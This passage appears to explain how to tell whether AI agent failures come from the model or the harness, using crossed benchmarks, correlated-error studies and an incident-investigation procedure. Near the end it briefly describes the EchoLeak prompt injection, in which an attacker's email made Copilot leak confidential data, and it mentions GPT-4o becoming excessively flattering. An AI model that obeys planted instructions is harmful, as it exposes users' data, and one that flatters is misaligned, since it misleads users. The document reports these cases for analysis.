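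Noise can account for only a small part of that third. Each average comes from 180 attempts, so if the attempts are independent, its standard deviation from chance is at most about 3.3 points here. Noise of that size would account for about 100 of the remainder of 956, so roughly nine-tenths of the remainder is interaction.

The same calculation gives very different shares for other benchmarks in the study. In the table, only the LOCA-Bench shares are the researchers' own.

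| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | Long software repairs | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work on a command line | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| VitaBench | Customer requests for deliveries, shops and travel | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| LOCA-Bench | Long plans with a very long record to keep track of | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The benchmarks differ in how much they leave to the harness, which may explain the range. On VitaBench, the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools, so the agent could act only through the benchmark's interface, and at least 98% of every pair's runs finished properly. On LOCA-Bench, the harness must select what to keep from a record that can fill the model's whole input. Codex CLI averaged 57% on that benchmark, and DeepAgents averaged 15%.

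The harness also changed how runs failed. In 300 attempts at LOCA-Bench, Kimi had six runtime errors in Codex CLI. In OpenCode it had 120, all timeouts. In DeepAgents it had 251, including timeouts and runs that hit a limit on repeated steps. Some of the failed runs in Pi CLI had already reached the correct final state when the program stopped. A company that saw only "task failed" in its logs might conclude from all these failures that the model can't handle long tasks.

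### Kimi K2.7 on office work

The most striking result is for Kimi on ClawMark, a benchmark of 100 office tasks that span several simulated working days. ClawMark scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. A run counts as validly completed if it ends normally and produces output that can be scored, even if the work is wrong.

| Harness | Kimi's average score | Runs validly completed | Runs with an announced action missing |
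|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100.0% | 6.8% |
| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99.3% | 40.5% |

The scores are lowest where nearly every run ended normally. In these runs, Kimi stopped without an error before doing most of the work. It used far fewer tokens, about 56,000 per attempt in Pi CLI compared with 3.2 million in OpenCode.

Shao Zhang and colleagues checked the runs for one possible cause. Sometimes Kimi's reasoning described the next step, but the response contained neither an action for the harness to carry out nor any visible text. The last column shows the number of runs in which this happened. In almost every such case, the model gave no further response.

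The missing actions found by the audit are a real fault, but they leave most of the gap in Kimi's scores unexplained. They occurred only in the two harnesses where Kimi did badly, yet in both, affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected ones. The 93% of Codex CLI runs without the fault also scored about 12, so preventing every missing action would hardly have raised the average. The fault was six times as common in Pi CLI as in Codex CLI, although Kimi scored the same in both, which is a reason not to treat equal scores as evidence of one shared failure.

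The other two models that took the test help to locate the problem. Averaging their scores gives this version of the two-by-two table:

| | Pi CLI or Codex CLI | OpenCode or DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 11.9 | 64.5 |
| MiniMax and Qwen | 58.7 | 60.2 |

Kimi can do the work, and both Pi CLI and Codex CLI can support a model that does it. Kimi fails only when it runs in one of these two harnesses, which is a very clear interaction between model and harness. The researchers suggest that these harnesses depend more on how consistently a model follows the expected format for actions. That explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it by changing the format.

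The interaction between a model and a harness can also depend on the task. On AgentSkillOS, which asks agents to choose among 200 written skills and produce files, Kimi in Pi CLI scored 95.9, the highest of all twelve pairs, so the earlier result does not mean that Kimi should never run in Pi CLI.

### Similar models in deliberately different harnesses

A different team, led by Yunbei Zhang, makes a stronger claim for the harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026). They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, provided the models are about equally capable, and they call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

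The researchers tested three models with three harnesses of their own. The minimal harness kept one growing record of the work and didn't retry a tool that had failed. The improved one shortened the record, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one also made the model check each step, detected repeated actions, and could return to an earlier point in the task. Each model-harness pair attempted 100 software problems twice, and the table gives the average percentage solved.

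| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Within a given harness, the best and worst models score 2.5 to 5 points apart. Moving a model from the minimal to the full harness adds 8.5 to 13 points. The average variance of a model's scores across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance of a harness's scores across models.

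This paper reports both runs of each pair, so noise can be separated from the interaction. Applying the formula to those runs gives about 3% for the model, 87% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 1% for noise. These percentages are also new calculations, not the researchers' own.

The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and in six of them the order of the two models reversed. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved problem in 200 attempts. The reversal between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 is more convincing, because Kimi led by 2.5 points in the improved harness and trailed by 5 in the full one.

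The researchers read the logs to find out why the scores rose. In the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of what it had learned, or broke something that had worked. The improved harness constrained the model more. In the full harness, the checks caught failed edits and useless tests before the model submitted. Someone who saw only the results from the minimal harness could easily have attributed these failures to poor reasoning by the model.

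Yunbei Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because a coding leaderboard scored them within one point of each other. The harnesses ranged from one that lacked nearly every safeguard to one that had most of them. Testing such similar models with such different harnesses will attribute a large share of the variation in results to the harness, almost regardless of the tasks. The design is fair for a thesis about models of similar strength, and the researchers don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. But an analyst can't use it to judge how much the harness matters among ordinary products, since many deployers begin with a framework that already retries failed calls.

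### Five models on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tested five openly released models in each of five harnesses that people use in practice (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code) on 107 medical tasks in four groups. They ran each task three times with each of the 25 model-harness pairs, for a total of 8,025 runs, which was enough to report noise separately.

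| Group of tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Processing clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Administrative work in a web browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness share, including the interaction, averages about a quarter. It is largest for long patient histories, where the harness helps determine which old records the model receives. Noise accounts for 40% in the third group because hardly any pair solved more than a tenth of those tasks, so a few lucky successes could change the ranking.

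The Binding Constraint Thesis would be false if a crossed test on long tasks found more variation between comparable models than between harnesses. *MedicalHarness* found more variation between models in all four groups, but its models range from 26 to 120 billion parameters and differ widely in ability, so defenders of the thesis can reply that the models weren't comparable. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no precise test of comparability and judge it from leaderboards, whose scores also depend on harnesses. The thesis will be hard to refute until someone supplies such a test.

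Wang and colleagues also compared how often the harnesses delivered an answer with how good the answers were, for each of the five models on the first two groups of tasks. In eight of these ten comparisons, average scores on questions that every harness had answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proportion of runs that ended with any answer differed by as much as 0.54. With Qwen, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced something that could be marked. Users may report that "the model failed" whether they get no answer or a wrong one, but here the harness mostly affected whether a run produced an answer.

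To find out which parts of a harness matter, the researchers built one whose mechanisms they could switch off individually. They ran two of the models in it.

- Summarising old messages keeps the record within the model's input limit. Without it, Qwen's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, mainly because the record outgrew the limit.
- A written plan shows the model which steps remain. Removing it made no clear difference to Qwen's success on browser tasks but cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 18% to about zero. Without a plan, that model stopped much sooner.
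- Hiding the tools behind a search function is meant to save space in the prompt. Qwen found the right tool and then called it by its own name instead of through the command that the harness required. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs. Its score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens.

The effect of one design choice, planning, depends on the model. If every company that used GPT-OSS left out the plan, all their products would give up early on long browser tasks. Someone who tested Qwen without the plan could wrongly conclude that leaving it out had nothing to do with the failure.

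*MedicalHarness* also gives a reason to be cautious about rankings. The researchers compared the best harness with the runner-up for each of the five models on each of the four groups. The lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of tasks in only two of these 20 comparisons. Different harnesses can therefore rank first for different models even when they perform about equally well.

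### Why the shares differ so much

The model's share is about 3% in Yunbei Zhang's test, 58% on average in *MedicalHarness*, and from 9% to 86% in *When Agents Fail*. These figures are compatible because a share measures how much the models in a test differed relative to how much the harnesses differed on those tasks. It changes when researchers choose other models, harnesses or tasks.

The SWE-bench-45 scores show that this effect is strong enough to make teams using the same data appear to disagree. With all four models and all four harnesses, the model's share is 34%. If the researchers had tested only OpenCode and Pi CLI, the two harnesses with the highest averages, the model's share would be 94% and the harness's 1%. If they had tested all four harnesses but only DeepSeek and Kimi, whose averages are close, the model's share would be 3% and the harness's 47%, with the rest due to interaction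 combined with noise.

The result in *MedicalHarness* also depended on which models were included. For long patient histories, the variance in scores across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when all five models were included, but 1.45 times when only the paper's three main models were included.

There is no general answer to how much of an AI product's performance comes from the model. An analyst can use a published estimate of the model's or harness's share only if the test included models and harnesses like the ones in the products that failed. If all the companies concerned use one of two very similar harnesses, the analyst can learn little about their products from the 34% attributed to the harness on SWE-bench-45.

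### What a share of variation leaves out

The decomposition divides up the variation in scores between pairs, so it doesn't show what share of the failures the models caused. On SWE-bench-45, even the best of the 16 pairs failed in 37% of its attempts. A problem that is too hard for every model in every harness adds nothing to the differences between pairs. The decomposition would also miss a defect common to all the models, which is possible because errors can be correlated between models. A model share of 3% is therefore compatible with a serious defect in all the models tested.

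A benchmark score is an average over many tasks chosen in advance that can be marked automatically, while an incident is usually one bad result that reached a person and may be very rare. Anthropic's first review of its security tests found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. A crossed test with 180 attempts for each pair would almost certainly have recorded none, and its shares would have described success at the task instead.

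The design is more useful than the published percentages to an analyst explaining a particular failure, because the percentages measure average performance. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, time limits and marking held constant. An analyst could run the inputs that failed through the same four combinations and count how often the same failure returns. Recording how each run ended would also help, because Kimi's results show that a timeout and an early stop can lead to equally bad scores.

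### Should a good model work in any harness?

People who blame the model can fairly reply that deployers will always use different harnesses, and that a robust model should cope with any reasonable one. On this view, the interaction between Kimi and Codex CLI is a weakness of Kimi, because other models cope with the same harness.

There is evidence that models differ in this respect. The table shows each model's lowest and highest percentages of validly completed runs across the four harnesses.

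| Model | SWE-bench-45 | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94–99% | 95–100% |
| Qwen | 81–98% | 76–100% |
| MiniMax | 48–95% | 32–98% |
| Kimi | 26–96% | 16–98% |

DeepSeek's completion rate, averaged over the four benchmarks it was tested on, stayed between 91.3% and 94.0% in all four harnesses, so each harness allows a model to finish its work properly. In DeepAgents, Kimi completes 16% of its LOCA-Bench runs and DeepSeek completes 95%, so DeepAgents alone does not seem to explain Kimi's low rate.

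But the models were also served differently. Shao Zhang and colleagues reached DeepSeek through its developer's own service, while they ran Kimi and MiniMax on their own machines with the serving software SGLang. A developer has good reason to make sure its service works with popular harnesses, so some of DeepSeek's steadiness may come from how it was served. Running it on the same machines as the others would show how much.

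A model can also complete its runs and still score poorly. Kimi completed every ClawMark run in Codex CLI and scored 12. DeepSeek, the steadiest model, completed at least 95% of its LOCA-Bench runs in every harness, but its results still depended heavily on the harness. It solved 21% of the tasks in DeepAgents and 51% in Codex CLI. Despite this steadiness in completing runs, its best result on SWE-bench-45 was 36%, well below the 63% that MiniMax reached in OpenCode.

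If a good model should work with any reasonable harness, a good harness should also work with any reasonable model. Shao Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing each harness's score with that of the best harness for the same model and benchmark, counting only points from validly completed runs. A harness that was always the best would score 100. OpenCode scored between 87 and 89 for all three models tested on every benchmark. Codex CLI scored 91 for Qwen but only 60 for Kimi. A defender of Kimi can use these figures to argue that Codex CLI is too demanding.

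A failure in a single model-harness pair can't show which of the two is at fault. If a model fails in one harness out of four, and the other models work well in that harness, the model has a weakness its developer should look into. If a harness fails with most models, its authors should investigate first. The ClawMark results fall between these cases, because Kimi failed in two of the four harnesses and both harnesses worked with the other models. This is some evidence that the fault lies with Kimi, but a test with only three models can't establish which of them behaves normally.

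Shao Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the same tasks in several harnesses, then test them in harnesses that weren't used in training. They also want harnesses to report clearly to the model whether an action was carried out or rejected. Most deployers can't train a model they rent or change the feedback from a harness they install, but they can try the model in a second harness before releasing the product.

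## Separating the causes with evidence from the field

A crossed test requires control over every model and every harness. An analyst investigating real incidents usually has less, perhaps a set of complaints, the model's API and one company willing to let the analyst inspect its product. Suppose customers of three banks complain that the banks' chatbots, which all run on model M, quoted wrong fees. The analyst can investigate in seven steps, starting with checks that may rule out a common cause.

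| Step | Favours the model | Favours a shared practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the mechanisms | Each log first goes wrong in the model's reply to a sound input | Each log first goes wrong at the same point before or after that reply |
| 2. Compare with chance | An excess of joint failures favours both causes equally | An excess of joint failures favours both causes equally |
| 3. List what the deployers share | They share only the model | They also share a template, framework or other practice |
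| 4. Find deployers who differ | Products on M without the practice fail too | Products with the practice on other models fail too |
| 5. Test the bare model | It fails as often as the product | It rarely fails |
| 6. Swap the model inside the product | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
| 7. Compare dates | Failures begin everywhere when M changes | Failures begin in each product when it adopts the practice |

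A failure that needs both the model and the practice gives a mixed result in steps 5 and 6. The bare model works, and so does another model in the same harness.

### The same failure or only the same symptom

Two chatbots can quote wrong fees that look alike to customers, even if one received last year's price list and the other misread the current one. The analyst should look in each product's logs for the first point where something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* repeats an example of two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking, and the other followed a misread stop sign. A database that recorded only the harm and a general technical cause could classify them as the same failure.

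An analyst without logs can still compare the wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in its test got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed among them at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. On some questions the models all made the same mistake, while on others their answers varied about as much as random guesses would.

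If all three banks' chatbots quote the same wrong fee, a common mechanism is more likely than if they quote three different ones. But a match is weaker evidence when one wrong answer is especially likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, and allows for this by considering how often the remaining models agree with each other when they get the same question wrong. The analyst could similarly ask several unrelated chatbots about the fee. If they all give the same wrong figure, it may come from an outdated web page.

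A single mechanism can cause different symptoms. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning made it forget things for some users and choose odd tools for others.

### How many joint failures to expect by chance

Products that often fail will sometimes fail on the same question by coincidence. If they fail independently, the chance that they all do so is the product of their separate failure rates:

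expected joint failure rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

ratio = observed joint failure rate ÷ expected joint failure rate

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a ratio that compares how often several automated decision-makers all fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance. A ratio of 1 matches chance, and a higher one means that the failures coincide more often.

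Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested whether commercial systems failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. The nine systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. On DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings, Microsoft's system failed on 21.7%, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. If these failures were independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). They actually failed together on 12.9%, about 4.9 times as many. Joint failures were more common than independence would predict in all eleven datasets.

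The ratio is hard to compare between groups of products because it rises steeply when failures are rare. On FLUENT, another speech dataset, the three systems failed on 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1% of recordings, and all three failed on about 1%. That gives a ratio of about 260, but the failures overlapped no more than on DIGIT. On both datasets, when the best system got a recording wrong, the other two both failed on it somewhat more than half the time.

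A high ratio can also arise without any shared fault if some questions are harder than others. Suppose 10% of customers' questions are hard, and each of three chatbots independently gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each chatbot then fails on 5% of questions, so the baseline for all three failing on the same question is 0.0125% (0.05³). The actual rate is 1.25% (10% × 0.5³), 100 times as high.

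Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their baseline because a case that is hard for one group of systems may be easy for another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline, using a method from psychological testing, and earlier findings of correlated errors became much weaker or in some cases reversed. But if the analyst estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, a defect that all the models share will make the affected questions look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the evidence of the defect.

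Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids that problem. The analyst could give the same questions to bank employees and see whether they also get them wrong. But people can fail together too. In a comparison by Toups and colleagues, dermatologists' diagnoses were right or wrong together even more consistently than those of automated systems. An excess of joint failures is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, but that cause may not be shared technology.

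### What the deployers share

For the next step, the analyst can use the coupling mechanisms from nuclear engineering as a checklist, asking each bank about its model version, serving provider, framework, prompt template, retrieval design, settings, suppliers and human review. If the banks share only the model, the model becomes the most likely cause. But the list may be incomplete. Someone comparing the two newspapers that printed the invented reading list might have listed many possible links before thinking of the syndicate that supplied it to both.

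Sharing a component doesn't necessarily make failures coincide. Bommasani and colleagues tested this first with training data. They trained groups of simple models to make predictions from credit and census records. In some groups, all the models used the same training examples, while in others each model used different examples from the same source. Failures generally coincided more when the models shared examples, but overall accuracy was nearly the same, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

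The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, the researchers built systems that judged whether a celebrity in a photo was wearing earrings or a necklace. Failures coincided most in systems trained from scratch, perhaps because these had learned the quirks of one small dataset. The researchers had expected failures to coincide most in systems based on the same foundation model, CLIP.

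In the second experiment, all the systems classified texts with the foundation model RoBERTa, but the researchers adapted it in different ways. Failures coincided most when the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Failures coincided less when they retrained all the weights, and the rate was about as low when they changed fewer than 0.1% of them. The systems' rate of shared failure therefore could not be predicted from how much of the model they shared, and the method of adaptation also mattered.

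That method is a deployer's choice, so these experiments support treating the model and the practice as separate possible causes. The experiments used small classifiers, and the results may not carry over to chatbots. If they do, products that rent a model are probably the most likely to fail together, because they most resemble the systems that left the weights unchanged, whose failures coincided most.

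Outsiders often can't find out what products share. In such cases, Bommasani and colleagues suggest measuring joint failures first, which requires only the ability to use each product. A high rate of joint failure could then justify giving auditors access to look for the shared part.

### Deployers who depart from the pattern

If the three banks share both M and a prompt template, the analyst needs products that have only one of the two. These products fill the empty cells of the two-by-two table, but they seldom appear in incident collections, so the analyst has to look for them.

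A product without complaints may still be failing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If nobody at a fourth bank has noticed a wrong fee, the analyst should test its chatbot with the questions that produced wrong answers elsewhere. A few correct answers would be weak evidence that the chatbot is sound, as they were for the car dealers' chatbot.

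Deployers who avoid a common practice may differ in other ways. A bank that wrote its own template may also have tested it more carefully and hired reviewers. The most useful comparison is therefore between products that differ as little as possible apart from the practice, such as one bank's chatbot before and after the bank adopted the common template.

### Testing the bare model and swapping it

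The bare-model control requires the same model version, settings and inputs as the failed conversations. The inputs are easy to get wrong, because an analyst who sends only the customer's question leaves out the product's system prompt and retrieved documents. A correct answer then shows that something in the product contributes to the failure, but not which part. The analyst can narrow down the cause by adding the documents, then the system prompt, and running the questions many times at each stage. If the wrong fees return when the documents are added, the cause lies in the retrieved text or in how the model reads it, and the rest of the harness is less likely to be at fault.

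If the bare model fails as often as the product, the cause is probably the model or its servers. The analyst can try to tell these apart by repeating the test on another company's servers.

In a model swap, the analyst replaces M and keeps the harness. If the failure disappears, the cause is M itself or an interaction between M and the harness, and the bare-model control can help tell which. If the failure remains, the shared practice is the likelier cause. But a harness written for M may fail with another model for a new reason, such as a reply it can't read, so equal failure rates before and after the swap could come from different faults. The analyst therefore has to compare mechanisms again.

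The replacement must also differ enough from M. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. One came from Google and the other from the company Writer, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An analyst who replaced one with the other would have learned almost nothing about whether the model caused a failure.

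### Why a failure can survive a swap and still lie in the models

Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and with similar methods, so the models can all have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

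Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more. But even after the researchers accounted for this, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. Companies that replace one leading model with another may therefore get less variety than they expect. The baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so some of this agreement could come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

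*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that agreement between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. On one set of 480 questions, 15 leading models were all wrong on 16, or 3.3%. An estimate based on the average correlation between pairs was only 0.11%. The gap remained when the test included only one model from each provider's family. An analyst should therefore count how often all the available models fail together rather than estimate it from pairs.

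A shared gap in training data is one way this can happen. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a simple case where a small group makes up a fraction p of the population. A random training sample of n people contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the group is one person in 1,000 and the sample has 1,000 people, that probability is about 37%. Every model trained on that sample may then fail the same people, and retraining on the same sample won't help. With a sample of 5,000 people, the probability falls to less than 1%. Real models train on far more data, but a bank's unusual type of account could still be missing from all of it.

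A shared practice can affect what looks like evidence of a shared model weakness, as a study of older models shows. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". But all three received the same standard prompt at the same low temperature, so the prompt could have contributed. Spiro's definition of error also raises the correlation, because it subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias.

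Hardy and Kim (2026) varied the prompts in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with each other more than with trained human raters. The choice of model, prompt or both reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim suggest that common training explains much of the other 85%. That is plausible, because lesson transcripts are rare on the internet and every model has to generalise from other text. But the 85% also includes differences between lessons and noise in the measure of learning, so it isn't an estimate of the models' shared defects.

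Models don't always fail alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. In Spiro's forecasting test, however, the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.74. The tasks and measures differed, so an analyst can't assume that two models that fail independently on one task will do so on another.

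The banks can try several replacement models and give the same input to an experienced employee. If the employee can find the correct fee in the documents and instructions that the chatbot received, but every model gets it wrong, the models are more likely to share a weakness. If the employee can't find it either, the input is probably at fault.

### What dates can reveal

A model update reaches every deployer of the updated version at the same time, whereas a framework update reaches each deployer only when it installs the update. If the three banks' chatbots began to fail on the day M changed, and their own software had not changed for weeks, the model update is probably the cause. If each chatbot began to fail when its bank installed a new framework version, in March, May and June, the cause is probably the framework.

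*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes sudden changes of both kinds. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had combined badly. In May, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In both cases, a user would have noticed only that a chatbot had suddenly become worse. But OpenAI's change was in the model and could affect any product that received the update, while xAI's could affect only products with that prompt.

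Even a model update may not reach everyone on the same day. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) recorded the names under which five models answered API requests in April 2026. Two names included a date, two gave only a model and version number, and DeepSeek's was the general alias "deepseek-chat". A provider can point an alias to a newer model without changing the customer's code. If one bank uses an alias and another a dated version, only the first will receive the update. The second bank's chatbot then shows what would have happened without it.

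Dates can mislead when several things change together. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new system prompt, so a failure that began on the release date could have come from either the model or the prompt. Some deployers also install framework updates automatically, so a framework fault can appear everywhere almost as quickly as a model fault.

A failure that persists after a model update doesn't rule out a model defect either. Toups and colleagues found that the error rate of Amazon's sentiment system on one dataset fell by 2.5 percentage points from 2020 to 2021. But the number of texts that it and two competitors all got wrong stayed the same, because Amazon's system corrected 78 of them and began to fail on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, only about 10% of the gain was on cases that the other systems had failed, although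 such cases made up 27% of those the improved system could have corrected.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose one of the banks lets the analyst run 100 test questions. Its chatbot answers 48 of them wrongly. The bare model gets 6 wrong, and another model in the bank's harness gets 41 wrong. Bayes' rule shows how far these results should change the analyst's opinion:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all explanations

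H is an explanation and E is the evidence. P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the tests, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true.

The analyst starts with a 60% probability that the model alone is at fault. She assumes that each test gives a misleading result one time in ten because of mistakes such as a wrong setting. For example, if the model alone were at fault, the bare model should fail often, so the low failure rate she observed would have a probability of 10%.

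| Explanation | Before the tests | Bare model rarely fails | Other model often fails | All three multiplied | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 3% |
| The practice alone | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 87% |
| Either one | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 5% |
| Only both together | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.186, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The analyst first thought the model was three times as likely as the practice to be the sole cause, but should now think the practice is 27 times as likely as the model.

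The assumed one-in-ten chance of a misleading test matters far more than the number of questions. If the bare model failed 48% of the time, it would get six or fewer of 100 questions wrong less than once in a billion billion trials. A mistake in the test is much more likely, so the analyst would gain more from checking the settings than from asking another thousand questions. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that a mistake in one test doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

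The difference between 48 and 41 failures could be due to chance, so it is not evidence that M is worse than the other model in this harness. The bare model also failed six times, so completely repairing the harness should still leave about 6 failures in 100, if the test conditions match the product's.

The calculation can only compare the explanations in the table. Suppose the failure needs both the bank's harness and a weakness that the two models share. The bare model would then rarely fail, and the other model would often fail in the harness, just as they would if the practice alone caused the failure. If the analyst had divided the initial 20% equally between these two explanations, each would end with about 44%. Further runs with the same two models could not separate them, so she would need to test a model without that weakness.

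### When each cause accounts for all the failures

People often want to know what percentage of a failure to blame on the model. One reasonable definition is the proportion of failures that would disappear without the model's contribution:

share = (failures now − failures without the factor) ÷ failures now

This works badly when a failure requires both causes. Suppose a payment assistant's model writes large amounts with a comma, such as "£1,200", and its harness reads a number only as far as the first comma. The assistant then pays £1. Of 100 payments, 40 are for £1,000 or more, and all 40 go wrong. None would go wrong with a model that writes "£1200", so the model's share is (40 − 0) ÷ 40, or 100%. The harness's share is also 100%, because a harness that accepts commas would prevent all 40 errors too.

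The shares add up to 200% because both calculations count the same 40 failures. Both are correct, since either repair would prevent every failure. If instead either cause were enough by itself, removing only one would prevent nothing, and both shares would be 0% even though the failures had a cause.

When failures depend on two causes that are both necessary, it is more useful to report how many failures would remain after each repair than to force the total to 100% by giving each cause half. Who should have prevented the failures is a separate question. An equal split would give each cause 50% in every such case, whether the developer had broken a documented promise about the format or the deployer had ignored a clear warning, so it would contain no information about the incident. The break-ins during Irregular's tests are a real case of this kind, since they depended on both the environments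 and the models.

### What an incident report must contain

Each step of the procedure depends on facts that may be impossible to recover a few months later. The most important are these:

| Record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and serving provider | To test the right model and compare the failure with the dates of updates |
| Full prompt, including the system prompt and earlier conversation | To find shared templates and repeat the failed request |
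| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | To give the bare model the same conditions |
| Framework and harness versions | To find known faults and the date of installation |
| Retrieved text, as the model received it | To judge whether it was sufficient and still correct |
| Review step: who checked what, and when | To distinguish a missing check from one that failed |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends collecting much of this. Under its recommendations, every incident report would give the exact model and system version, and details such as the temperature and the random seed, a number that helps to reproduce the model's choices. It also recommends that developers and deployers keep complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs, with a record of changes to the model and the surrounding code. The report would contain an edited version of this material, and investigators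 could request the sensitive parts. The paper's checklist also covers the tools an agent used, but it has no entry for human review. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* partly fills that gap by recommending records of oversight structures and approval procedures.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what is lost without such records. Hidden instructions in an attacker's email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* names several possible contributors. The harness did not filter the email or block the harmful output, and the model may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Public information doesn't show which of these happened inside the model or why the filters failed. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell whether products with similar filters or the same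 model are still at risk.

Keeping all logs creates a privacy risk, because they can contain private conversations. The paper reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a bank with such an arrangement discovers a pattern of wrong fees after six months, it can find out what the model received only from its own logs.

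Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't contain the activity logs, system details and tool information that the paper recommends collecting. The AI Incident Database has a scheme for classifying technical causes, which marks each one as "known" or "potential", but nobody has applied it to the whole database. The scheme's labels can also be too broad to help much. For example, the label for the cause of one chatbot's offensive remarks was "distributional bias", which doesn't show whether the problem came from the training data or from instructions to the people who rated the model's answers.

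Proposed and official report forms ask for more, but they differ, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Commission's template asks what went wrong, what the likely cause was, and for details that identify the product, such as its software version. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University would add technical documentation about the model and its data. The OECD's framework asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several systems interacted. A software version could help an analyst find a shared framework, but the analyst would still need the prompt to find a shared prompt template. The paper itself proposes that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, so that a guess about the model version isn't later taken as fact.

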